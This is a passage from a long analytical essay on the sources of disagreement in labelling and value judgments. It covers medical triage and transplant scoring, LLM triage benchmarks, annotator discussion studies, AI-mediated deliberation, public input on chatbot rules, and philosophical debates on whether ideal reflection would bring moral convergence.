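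The scheme counts survival only up to five years. Apply the same limit to the three patients with one bed, and A's expected gain falls from 20 years to 2, while B's is 3. B then wins, and would win under any limit shorter than 18 years. Because the limit leaves out a young patient's later decades, a scheme designed around years of life can favor older people. *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), from PSC Support and other patient groups, says the limit was used because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began. If so, the scheme left out later years because of missing data, and nobody had to defend that as a judgment about their value.

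More data could extend the horizon, but they wouldn't show that it should be extended. Patients who wait longer don't necessarily die more often, and after the change, death rates on the list became more equal across ages. Someone who wants everyone on the list to face a similar risk of dying may think the scheme is working well. In America, five-year survival draws the opposite complaint. In public comments on the lung weights, two directors of a Florida transplant programme object that counting it so heavily puts older patients at a disadvantage. The American score rewards long survival after the operation, while the British one rewards the difference the operation makes.

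### Language models and their reference answers

Researchers who test language models on triage need an answer key, which determines what counts as good performance. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) used 39,375 patients from a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Its answer key was the ESI level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned each patient at the time, with a senior colleague's help in doubtful cases. Of the seven models tested, all from 2025, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, matching the physicians' level for about 62% of patients, with a weighted kappa of about 0.47.

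That is lower than the 0.70 between nurses and a physician, although the hospitals and methods differ. The models worked from the medical record, while the physicians had seen the patients, so some of the disagreement may come from tacit knowledge that nobody recorded. It may also come from a model that is right where a physician was wrong, or from one that is more cautious. Quadratic weighted kappa doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also penalises placing a patient one level too low as much as placing one a level too high, whereas trauma surgeons who accept 5% undertriage and 50% overtriage treat undertriage as the worse error.

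In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini read notes on two children at a time and judged which was the more acute case. It was right 73% of the time over 228,104 visits, against 50% for guessing, and it did better when the two children differed more in acuity. Comparing patients is closer to what a nurse does on a busy night than assigning levels is. But the model was asked which child was more acute, not who should be seen first, and a hospital that used its answers to decide the order would be adopting the rule that picks C.

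Results depend heavily on the choice of cases. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026) reports that agreement between models and human raters has ranged from a kappa of 0.125 to 0.899 across studies. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) note in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* that most such studies use invented patients, and used real conversations from emergency departments instead. Six models reached 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), but half of its 50 written cases needed immediate emergency care, so a model that sent everyone to hospital would have got those 25 right. The models did confuse cases that needed a routine appointment with cases that could be managed at home, and such errors can waste a clinic's time or leave a patient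 worrying.

Newer models will probably predict who gets worse more accurately than these did. A developer could then score them against deaths and intensive care admissions, which would keep physicians' mistakes out of the labels. But those labels would also leave out anything that makes a patient urgent without putting her life at risk, such as a kidney stone.

### How much of the disagreement is about values?

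Two clinicians who disagree about a patient may simply be making different guesses about what will happen to him. The study by Mohan and colleagues was an attempt to pull the two sources apart. They gave 168 emergency physicians 30 written trauma cases, half of which met the guidelines for transfer, and fitted a model from signal detection theory:

log-odds of transfer = −*c* + *d* × *X*

*X* is 1 if the guidelines call for a transfer and 0 if they don't. The number *d*, the doctor's sensitivity, measures how well her decisions separate the two kinds of patient. The number *c* is her threshold. A high threshold means she is reluctant to transfer anybody. A doctor may miss serious injuries because she can't recognise them, or because she recognises them well enough but transfers patients only when she is very sure.

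Doctors had both low average sensitivity (0.77) and a high average threshold (1.45), and they varied a good deal on each. The median doctor failed to transfer 80% of the patients who qualified, but this is less serious than it sounds, because the most common failure was delaying the transfer for another scan. Doctors were also more likely to transfer patients with penetrating injuries, such as stab wounds, even though these patients were no more likely to qualify than those with blunt injuries. This is an error of prediction, whatever the doctor's values. A later paper, *Testing the feasibility, acceptability, and preliminary effect of a novel deliberate practice*, names diagnostic error as a major cause of departures from the guidelines. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (2026) lists diagnostic error separately from risk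 preferences.

A doctor's threshold for transferring a patient reflects more than her values. In Mohan and colleagues' data, doctors had higher thresholds if their hospital had no established affiliation with a trauma centre. They may have valued their patients' lives just as much but found transfers harder to arrange. A cleaner test would be to ask each doctor how likely a serious injury is, and then whether she would transfer the patient. Doctors who give the same probability but make opposite decisions either weigh the possible mistakes differently or work under different pressures, and one could ask them which.

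On an ordinary day in an emergency department, most disagreement is probably about facts or about how to apply the scale. The people who wrote the scale and the benchmarks have already settled many of the questions of value, and the nurse on duty rarely reopens them. These questions return when resources are scarce, but even then better prediction can change a ranking without any change of values. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports on a new score that, like the present six-level system, is meant to put the most urgent heart transplant candidates first. It separated patients who would soon die from those who wouldn't with an average AUC of 0.81, against 0.69 for the present system. When researchers reran 45,530 past allocations with the new score, 67% of the people who had received hearts moved down the list.

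Two cardiologists who had argued about one of those patients might both have wanted the heart to go to the sickest person, in which case one of them was wrong about who that was. The new score would help them because it was built to predict death without a transplant. It would be less useful to a colleague who wanted the heart to go where it would add the most years. She would also need a prediction of survival after a transplant, and a weight for combining the two predictions.

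## What discussion and structured elicitation achieve

Teams that label data can have annotators discuss the items they disagree about, or ask them for more than a single label, such as a range of acceptable answers or the reasons for a choice. This usually reduces disagreement, though how much depends on the task. What the reduction means for the specification depends on why it happened.

Suppose two annotators, Ines and Paul, disagree about whether a comment is toxic, discuss it, and then give it the same label. One of them may have made a mistake, such as overlooking the word "not", or lacked context, such as the message the comment replied to. Paul may have changed his standard because Ines convinced him that a well-meant remark can be toxic. Or he may have conceded while still thinking her wrong, because she cared more or he wanted to finish. In every case, the team sees two matching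 labels. But if Paul only conceded, the same disagreement will recur with the next annotator who shares his standard.

### Sleep stages and sarcastic reviews

Errors and missing context seem to explain much of the disagreement in sleep staging, in which technologists read recordings of a sleeper's brain waves and other signals and assign each half-minute to one of five stages. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three certified technologists score 1,920 half-minutes separately. The technologists disagreed on 29% of them, then met to discuss 30 of the disputed ones. They had no time limit and could declare a case irresolvable, but they agreed on all 30. Some had set their screens to different scales, so the same wave looked bigger to one than to another. In three cases, settling an earlier half-minute also settled the later one. One technologist's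 original labels matched the final ones with a kappa of only 0.02, and the majority vote of the original labels reached only 0.54.

A few of these agreements may have been closer to conventions, since technologists are unlikely to care much which stage they assign to a transition. A brain can take minutes to pass from one sleep stage to the next, and the researchers suspect that some cases were hard because the scorers had to choose one stage or the other.

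Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 crowd workers for a larger experiment with two tasks. In the relation task, workers used a written definition to judge whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. In the sarcasm task, they judged without a definition whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. The researchers chose reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two. Workers first labelled items alone. Those who disagreed then argued in a text chat, usually in groups of three with one dissenter, in two rounds an hour apart. At the end, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved if everyone in the group chose the same label. The analysis covered the 308 groups with enough active members.

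Workers were more accurate on the 25 relation sentences with a known answer after discussing them. Workers who just looked at an item again, or learned how others had voted, didn't improve significantly, although only about 25 people tried each of these alternatives.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to find out when groups agreed. Workers had picked the causes of their disagreement from a list, and the predictors were the share of the group that picked each one. The last column below gives the factor by which each coefficient multiplies the odds of agreement (e raised to the coefficient).

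| | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone called the case subjective, compared with no one | −2.16 | 0.12 |
| Everyone blamed contradictory evidence, compared with no one | −1.48 | 0.23 |
| Everyone blamed a fuzzy definition, compared with no one | −1.45 | 0.23 |
| Two against one, compared with one against one | −0.67 | 0.51 |
| Sarcasm task, compared with relation task | +0.61 (not significant) | 1.84 |

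If a three-person group would otherwise have an even chance of agreeing, its chance is about one in three when one member calls the case subjective and about one in ten when all three do. Workers made this judgment with their final answers, after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to settle it.

The sarcasm task produced more initial disagreement, but its cases were not significantly harder to resolve, and the estimate suggests they were, if anything, easier. One reason may be that the regression compares groups that blamed the same causes. Workers blamed fuzzy definitions more often for sarcasm (43%) than for relations (28%), so the estimate for fuzzy definitions already includes some of what makes sarcasm hard. Sarcasm is also subjective but hardly value-laden. A worker who concedes that a glowing toaster review was probably sarcastic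 gives up nothing he cares about, whereas Paul would have to give up a view about how people should treat each other.

### Ranges, context and guidelines

One of the two tasks in *Judgment Sieve* comes closer to Paul's situation, because workers rated how toxic Wikipedia comments were. In the other, they rated how similar two words were. Instead of choosing a single point on the scale, each worker marked the range of ratings they would accept. A wide range means that the worker is unsure, and the average width of the ranges is the item's *ambiguity*. Narrow ranges in different places mean that workers are sure of different answers. For annotators *i* and *j*, on a scale from 0 to 1,

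disagreement = (width of *j*'s range) − (share of *i*'s range that *j*'s range covers)

The first term accounts for wide ranges overlapping with others by chance. If Ines marks 0.7 to 0.9 and Paul marks 0.1 to 0.3, the disagreement is 0.2. If both mark 0.7 to 0.9, it is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

To reduce ambiguity, the researchers supplied context, such as the message a Wikipedia comment was answering. To reduce disagreement, they had small groups of other workers discuss the items in a chat and write guidelines, such as "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic." New annotators then rated the items with either the context or the guidelines. Among the 10% of items that were initially most ambiguous, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word similarity and 25.7% for toxicity. Among the 10% with the most initial disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word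 similarity but only 11.2% for toxicity.

Each task had 50 items, so a tenth is five items, with about five raters each. Items chosen for their extreme scores also tend to score less extremely the next time, even without any intervention. As a partial check on this, new annotators also rated the same items with context, and disagreement did not fall significantly. But over all 50 items, the guidelines had no significant effect on disagreement either. Some guidelines were too narrow to help with other comments, and others left people to argue about what counts as condescending.

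Context made annotators surer of their own toxicity ratings, but average disagreement rose by 3.5%. The rise fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance, so it may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that understanding a comment's setting revealed new disagreements about what toxicity means. That would make sense if vague rating ranges had been hiding a difference in standards, since two people who don't know what happened can easily seem to agree about it.

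The annotators whose disagreement fell had also not joined any discussion. They had read rules written by a few strangers and, like annotators given a policy, may have applied them without changing their own views of toxicity.

### Precedents

Annotators who follow guidelines apply an abstract rule to a particular case. In *case-based* methods, they reason from earlier decisions instead, as some courts do. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes that people or AI systems retrieve similar past cases, select the ones that apply, and base their judgment on those. Chen (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, describes a version for annotators. For each new item, an annotator browses past items and sorts the relevant ones into positive precedents, which resemble the new item, and negative precedents, which differ from it in an important way. Annotators who used precedents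 gave more consistent judgments than those who didn't.

This method suits tacit knowledge well because people can see that two messages are alike without defining harassment. It also produces a record of reasons that others can inspect. In the case of the man who complimented a woman from Ohio on her English, Ines might cite an earlier post that moderators hid because it treated a member as a foreigner, and Paul might cite a clumsy compliment that they left up. Anyone reading both files could see that Ines and Paul disagree about whether the man's intention makes his comment more like the clumsy compliment.

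The file wouldn't show who was right. Annotators who follow precedents faithfully will mostly reproduce the standard of whoever decided the earlier cases, which would be Ines's if she labelled them.

### Statements drafted by a machine

A group can also look for a statement that all its members accept, and language models can now draft such statements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system for this, the Habermas Machine, and tested it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants, typically in groups of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

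Each group member privately wrote a short opinion. One model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election among the drafts. The members then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system produced revised statements in the same way, and the members ranked those too. In a comparison with human mediators, members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were ordinary participants, not professionals.

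Members also stated their positions before and after the discussions. In the first of three main samples, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, a net shift of about one in five of the divided groups. More than 60% of all groups were still divided. Tessler and colleagues also measured the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a proposal and the share that disagreed, which grew by about 8 percentage points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one switch in every five discussions.

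After each discussion, participants said whether their view had changed. In 60.3% of cases it hadn't, and in 30.1% it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in 66.6% of cases they said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. The two majorities must overlap, so in at least 27% of cases participants preferred the group's statement without reporting any change of mind. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement". A good statement can also describe both sides. For example, five people could all endorse a statement that young people deserve a voice and need better teaching about politics, and still split three to two on whether to let them vote at 16.

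The experiment changed opinions in some disputes about values. In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to resemble the British population discussed nine questions over three weeks. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the system doesn't check facts, so some of the change may have come from participants learning new information from one another.

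Even an AI mediator requires a decision about fairness, because its designers must choose how to combine the predicted votes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine, explains that the designers could change the counting rule to give minorities more weight. An earlier system tried rules ranging from weighing everybody equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. A newer language model would probably draft better statements than the Habermas Machine's Chinchilla-based models, but somebody would still have to choose the counting rule. The essay also warns that the Habermas Machine may predict votes less accurately for people who write in non-standard English.

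### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI developers have used similar methods to decide how a chatbot should behave, a much broader question than toxicity. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote and identifies points of consensus and division. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a model trained on the resulting rules showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. A method that looks for widely supported rules helps less, though, on questions where no rule has wide support, and the chatbot must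 still respond somehow when users ask such questions.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports where disagreement remained after a similar exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and expressing uncertainty, and disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure partly depends on how the ranking model interpreted the Spec, which OpenAI calls inherently underspecified.

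OpenAI adopted some of the changes the answers suggested, deferred others, and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It also accepts that some disagreements reveal "value tradeoffs and cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone". A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, complains that a handful of employees still shape these systems through opaque internal processes. Public input at least makes some of their choices visible, because readers can compare what people asked for with what the company did.

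The same participants also gave reasons by writing criteria for each prompt or rating them from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria in *CoVal*. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The researchers released both the full set of criteria, which keeps such conflicts, and a core set of at most four compatible criteria per prompt. The core set for this question has no criterion about religion. The researchers acknowledge that the core set often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

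Scoring a chatbot's answer against the full set requires more choices. Each criterion that the answer meets contributes

(average rating) × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 16^(1/4) = 10 points, the same as a criterion that one person wrote in and rated at 10. A different exponent would give more or less weight to that one person, and the participants' answers don't determine which exponent is right.

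In a follow-up, people chose the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking of a pair about 75% of the time. As with large panels of annotators, the average is easier to predict than individual choices, and more participants would make it more stable. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about AI and found, with very little sampling error, that 64% feared job losses. But respondents couldn't reply to one another, and a survey like this can only record disagreement, not reduce it.

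### Pressure, fatigue and time

Agreement at the end of a discussion may reflect pressure. Schaekermann and colleagues offered crowd workers a bonus of 50 cents per case if everyone in the group chose the right answer, so a dissenter could cost the others money. They allowed "irresolvable" as an answer partly to counter this pressure, and workers couldn't see one another's final choices when making their own. Even so, groups in which one person wrote most of the messages agreed more often than groups whose members wrote about the same amount. The talkative member may have worn the others down. But when groups agreed on a relation sentence, those with one dominant writer also tended to be correct more often, perhaps because that person had usually noticed something in the text.

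When two workers disagreed with a third, the group settled on the majority's original answer about half the time. The researchers took this as evidence against groupthink. The result shows that many groups didn't simply adopt the majority's answer, but it doesn't show that dissenters often persuaded the others, because the other half includes groups that never agreed as well as groups in which the dissenter won.

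Workers' accounts of their discussions also suggest that pressure was not the whole explanation. Some said that others had pointed out words they had overlooked or assumptions they had made, and one reread a review and decided that the whole thing was a joke. Workers could have invented such reasons to justify giving in, but an overlooked word is easy to check, and accuracy on the relation sentences did improve.

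Tessler and colleagues tested the worry about fatigue more directly. Their participants might have preferred the revised statements only because they had spent time writing criticisms. In a separate experiment, everyone wrote criticisms, but the system ignored them when producing some of the revised statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the criticisms above those that didn't. Another 372 people read one another's opinions without mediation, and their positions didn't converge. Members of mediated groups didn't move further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way. The majority still gained support more often than the minority, in 29 to 32% of discussions compared with 20 to 26%.

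These controls make it likely that people were responding to what the statements said, but they don't distinguish people who changed their values from people who conceded. Asking people again in private a month later would help, because those who conceded out of politeness or tiredness would have little reason to repeat the answer. But Tessler and colleagues recorded positions immediately before and after each session, and the discussions among crowd workers ended the same day. OpenAI invited 685 of its participants back but gave them new answers to rank, so their rankings can't show directly whether they had kept their views.

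OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* describes projects that the company funded to collect public views on AI. Many of the teams reported that public opinion changed frequently, even from one day to the next. If people's views change that much without a discussion, a shift measured an hour after one may be partly noise. The update suggests consulting people thoroughly enough to find the values that hardly change, or often enough to notice real changes.

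A moderation team could easily run a better test. After a month, it could privately send Paul a new batch of comments, including some well-meant remarks, and ask him whether each one is toxic and, separately, whether he would accept hiding it as the forum's rule. If Ines changed his mind, he should now answer yes to both questions about the well-meant remarks. If he conceded, he may go on answering no to the first and yes to the second for years.

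## Whether ideal reflection would bring agreement

When a moderation team asks Paul the same question again a month later, it learns whether he has kept his view, but not what he would think if he knew every relevant fact, had unlimited time and had no bias. Perhaps under those conditions he and Ines would agree about what is toxic, and everybody else would agree about what is fair and which patient should get the last bed.

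The argument that contested targets are a separate problem assumes that informed, sincere judges can apply different standards. If enough information and thought would remove every such difference, the missing specification of "toxic" would be a gap in knowledge rather than a separate problem, though a gap that is very hard to fill. Eliciting people's judgments still couldn't fill it today, because nobody has completed that process of reflection.

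### Ideal observers

In a 1952 article, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say how any *ideal observer* would react to it. According to a summary hosted by EPFL, this observer knows every nonmoral fact and is "omnipercipient", meaning she can imagine everything, including what each person goes through, as vividly as if she were perceiving it. She is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left moral facts out of her knowledge to avoid arguing in a circle, since her reactions are supposed to explain what moral facts are.

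In the case of the man who complimented a woman from Ohio on her English, an ideal observer would know that he meant well and would feel both the woman's weariness and the man's embarrassment. If every such observer would condemn the remark, it is toxic and Paul is mistaken. He could have every fact right and still be mistaken, because he may never have imagined vividly enough being taken for a foreigner in his own country. He and Ines would also be contradicting each other, since both are making claims about how the same observer would react. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) counts this in Firth's favour, because theories that tie moral claims to somebody's state of mind often struggle to explain how people can really disagree.

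The theory works only if all ideal observers react alike. If half of them would condemn the remark and half would excuse it, a specification built on the theory would give no answer. Two normal people could know and feel all the same things, yet one might care more about hurt and the other about blame. Firth's list of the ideal observer's traits does not clearly rule this out.

### Reflective equilibrium

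According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium* begins with the considered judgments a person already holds. Rawls wanted to use the judgments that people make calmly and with some confidence. The person then looks for principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, and she continues until they fit.

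Paul's principle is that a comment is toxic if the writer means to demean somebody or knowingly risks it. Suppose a teenager repeats a slur from a song with no idea what it means. Paul feels that this comment is toxic, but his principle excludes it. He could give up that judgment or extend the principle to writers who should have known better. If he extends it, he has to ask whether the man who praised the woman's English should have known better too. Ines might also meet an awkward case, such as a polite factual correction that makes members of some group feel unwelcome. Each could move towards the other's view without any pressure to agree.

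Reflective equilibrium might lead people to converge. But as Freivogel (2023) points out in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Rawls, its most famous advocate, asked whether everyone would arrive at the same equilibrium and declined to speculate.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to a machine. He asked what a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than any person, ought to do once engineers knew how to make it do what they chose. He illustrated the basic idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so, in a sense, Fred wants box B.

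*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) extends this to all of humanity and to much harder questions. Yudkowsky defines it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. Three quantities describe how well the extrapolation works for a person. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how far the person contradicts himself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to him as he is now. In Fred's case the distance is short, because he would accept box B at once.

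Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that a single grand theory of morality was waiting for people to find it, though his proposal is often taken to assume that everyone would converge. The machine he proposed would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement isn't decided by majority vote. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version in which the machine would likewise do what people would want only to the extent that most of them would want the same things. For example, nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about much else.

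Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect some convergence. He thinks people's moral ideas have improved greatly over a few thousand years, citing slavery and segregated buses as practices that once seemed normal and now appal people. Slavery's defenders lost support once it became harder to ignore what slavery did to the enslaved, as one would expect if they had been making a mistake. But agreement can also spread because one side wins a war or controls the schools, so agreement alone doesn't show how much of it came from better reasons.

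### The burdens of judgement

Rawls later argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that reasonable people go on disagreeing because of what he called the *burdens of judgement*, which don't include stupidity, bias or selfishness. Evidence can be complicated and point both ways. People can agree about which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Concepts are vague in hard cases. People's life experiences shape how they weigh evidence and values, and those experiences differ a great deal in a modern society. Often there are good reasons on both sides, and no society has room for every value.

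Ideal conditions would lift some of these burdens. Somebody who knew every fact would have no conflicting evidence left, and unlimited time should help with hard cases. The effect on differences that come from people's lives is less clear. A woman who has heard remarks about her English for thirty years may give more weight to hurt, while a man whose town once shamed him for a clumsy compliment may give more weight to intention. If each has learned something the other hasn't, Firth's observer would know both lessons and could combine them. But if their lives have simply made them care about different things, full knowledge of both lives won't show how much weight to give hurt and intention.

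Rawls was describing citizens of a free country, who have limited time and incomplete information. His list of the sources of reasonable disagreement makes it easy to understand why actual people keep disagreeing, but it can't show whether ideal people would disagree too.

### Starting points and order

Philosophers have long worried that the outcome of reflective equilibrium depends on the views people start with. Kelly and McGrath argued in 2010 that people could follow the method perfectly and still end up far apart because their initial views were so different. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, think the problem is more fundamental, and wrote a computer simulation to show it.

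They describe each case by the answers to five yes-or-no questions. A rule consists of a central case and a *tolerance*, the share of answers that may differ from it. Some cases come with an intuition that the rule should or shouldn't cover them. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, an agent can move the central case, change the tolerance, drop the intuition, or postpone the decision.

Even a version with three questions shows how people who start together can part. Suppose the questions about a comment are whether it uses insulting words, whether it concerns a group, and whether the writer meant to hurt. Two agents both begin with the central case YYY and allow one answer to differ. The compliment about the woman's English is NYN, which differs twice, so the rule excludes it. Both agents feel that it is toxic and want to move the central case by as little as possible. There are two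 equally small moves:

| New central case | Comments that the new rule calls toxic |
|---|---|
| NYY | NYY, YYY, NNY, NYN |
| YYN | YYN, YYY, NYN, YNN |

Both rules now cover the compliment, but they differ on other comments, even though neither agent has misunderstood anything. The first rule covers a politely worded remark meant to wound one person (NNY), whereas the second excludes that remark and covers one in which a man cheerfully calls his brother an idiot (YNN).

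With five questions there are 32 cases and (5 − 1) × 2⁵ = 128 possible equilibria, apart from the trivial ones that accept or reject everything. If all were equally likely, two agents would reach the same one by chance less than 1% of the time. When Baumgaertner and Lassiter started ten agents with a diverse set of rules, they usually ended in close to ten different equilibria. Starting everyone with the same rule helped, though agents with more intuitions still diverged more, because each intuition that conflicts with the rule gives them another chance to diverge. The agents tended to agree only when they also took the cases in the same order, handled conflicts in the same way, had the same number of intuitions and ranked the features of a case in the same way.

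Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people would find agreement even harder, since the model makes it easy for each agent to reach an equilibrium. That doesn't quite follow for agreement between agents, because an agent in the model never reconsiders a case it has accepted or rejected. This guarantees that every agent finishes, but it also locks in early judgments. A person with unlimited time could start again with the cases in a different order and notice that she had reached a different result. The agents also never talk to each other, as people can.

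Freivogel used a different model, in which agents can revise their earlier commitments. An agent starts with views on seven sentences, which logical arguments connect, and looks for a theory that fits them. The computer scores each combination of views and theory:

score = 0.55 × (fit between theory and views) + 0.35 × (simplicity and scope of the theory) + 0.10 × (closeness to the starting views)

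For example, an agent believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and that nobody may push a man in front of the trolley to stop it. One theory holds that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing somebody. It explains the first and third views but contradicts the second. With these weights, the agent adopts the theory and gives up the view that the bystander may divert the trolley. An agent more attached to its starting views might have kept all three and looked for another theory.

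Freivogel simulated pairs of agents with different random starting views. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one equilibrium, and in 648 of those, about a quarter, both agents had the same one. The share of pairs whose views could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of that rise came from agents removing contradictions within their own views, since random starting views often contradicted themselves and any pair containing such an agent counted as incompatible.

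Freivogel also tried every possible set of starting views in each of 30 logical structures. Typically, about 870 starting points led to only 22 end points, so reflection ruled out a great deal. Yet in every structure, each sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another. Freivogel concludes that the method allows several justified answers without allowing just any answer. That seems a fair reading of his results, though real people share a biology and much of a culture, so they start much closer together than random sets of sentences do.

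Both simulations show that being careful and consistent isn't enough to produce agreement, though neither shows that people would disagree after ideal reflection. Agreement also requires something else, such as a moral fact everyone can detect, a common human nature, or people's influence on one another. Some people sympathetic to Yudkowsky's approach have had the same doubt. One commenter in the forum thread *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* pointed out that even a single person's moral views might settle differently depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, or never settle.

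### The Axiom of Rational Convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, use the name *Axiom of Rational Convergence* for the assumption that, under ideal conditions, rational agents who kept talking would end up with a single ethics. They call the axiom doubtful, and optional in the same way as Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Dropping Euclid's axiom gives a different geometry, which may suit the surface of a sphere better. Similarly, they think AI safety research can treat disagreement as permanent.

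*Mistake Theory* is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for the view that people disagree because somebody has made an error. Leibo and colleagues place Firth, Rawls and Yudkowsky in this tradition. The label suits Firth best, since Rawls listed reasons for disagreement that involve no error and Yudkowsky planned for the possibility that people's wishes never cohere. Leibo and colleagues are more convincing when they say that Yudkowsky's CEV gives an imagined, improved humanity authority over the actual one. They worry that pursuing one true set of values can become coercive, because it treats people with other values as mistaken.

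To cast doubt on the axiom, they point to disagreements that seem to survive education, information and time to think. For example, cultures differ over whether a fair share should be equal or should depend on need, effort or rank. This is good evidence about actual people but weaker evidence about ideal ones, because nobody has observed the ideal conditions. One of the works they cite concerns motivated reasoning, in which people defend what they already want to believe, and people who do that aren't reflecting under ideal conditions. Defenders of the axiom can always reply that people needed more time or less bias, which makes the axiom hard to refute and is also a reason not to rest a design on it.

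Leibo and colleagues go further and largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion. They argue that what counts as good evidence depends on norms that vary between societies, as table manners do. They don't assume convergence on any kind of question. People also learn most of their rules without knowing what the rules are for, so someone answering a question often can't tell whether she is relying on a principle everyone shares or a local custom.

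If that is right, it threatens the division between the tacit and the normative source. Agreement that a photograph contains a pedestrian would be one more local custom, and people would lack a specification of "pedestrian" and of "toxic" for much the same reason. But Leibo and colleagues still distinguish disagreements that better information and discussion might resolve from those that arise because people's values are incompatible, and say that the second kind calls for managing conflict. That distinction is enough to support the division between the two sources. An engineer can notice that annotators agree about pedestrians once they see a sharper photograph, and that Ines and Paul still disagree when they have all the facts, without settling what a fact is.

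Local customs do make the sorting harder. An annotator may feel as sure that a comment is rude as she does that an image shows a pedestrian. The team therefore can't rely on her certainty and would have to show the comment to people from elsewhere.

### A right answer and agreement about it

Whether there is a correct answer about what is fair and whether people would reach it are separate questions, but some philosophers connect them closely. Baumgaertner and Lassiter read Michael Smith as holding that *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, can be true only if rational people would converge in their moral views.

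A realist doesn't have to accept that. Firth's ideal observer knows every fact except the moral ones. If moral facts don't depend on anyone's reactions, she could know everything else and still get them wrong, and two such observers could make different mistakes. The realist would then say that either Ines or Paul is right, but expect them never to agree.

Someone who denies that there are independent moral facts can still expect reflection to bring agreement. Nearly everyone finds the smell of rotting meat disgusting, though few people think the meat would be disgusting if no animal could smell. People agree because their noses are alike. If their moral feelings are also alike, enough reflection might lead them to a shared ethics even without independent moral facts. Firth's theory is somewhat similar. It makes moral truth depend on an observer's attitudes, which is why the EPFL summary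 contrasts it with moral realism, but it gives the same answer for everyone.

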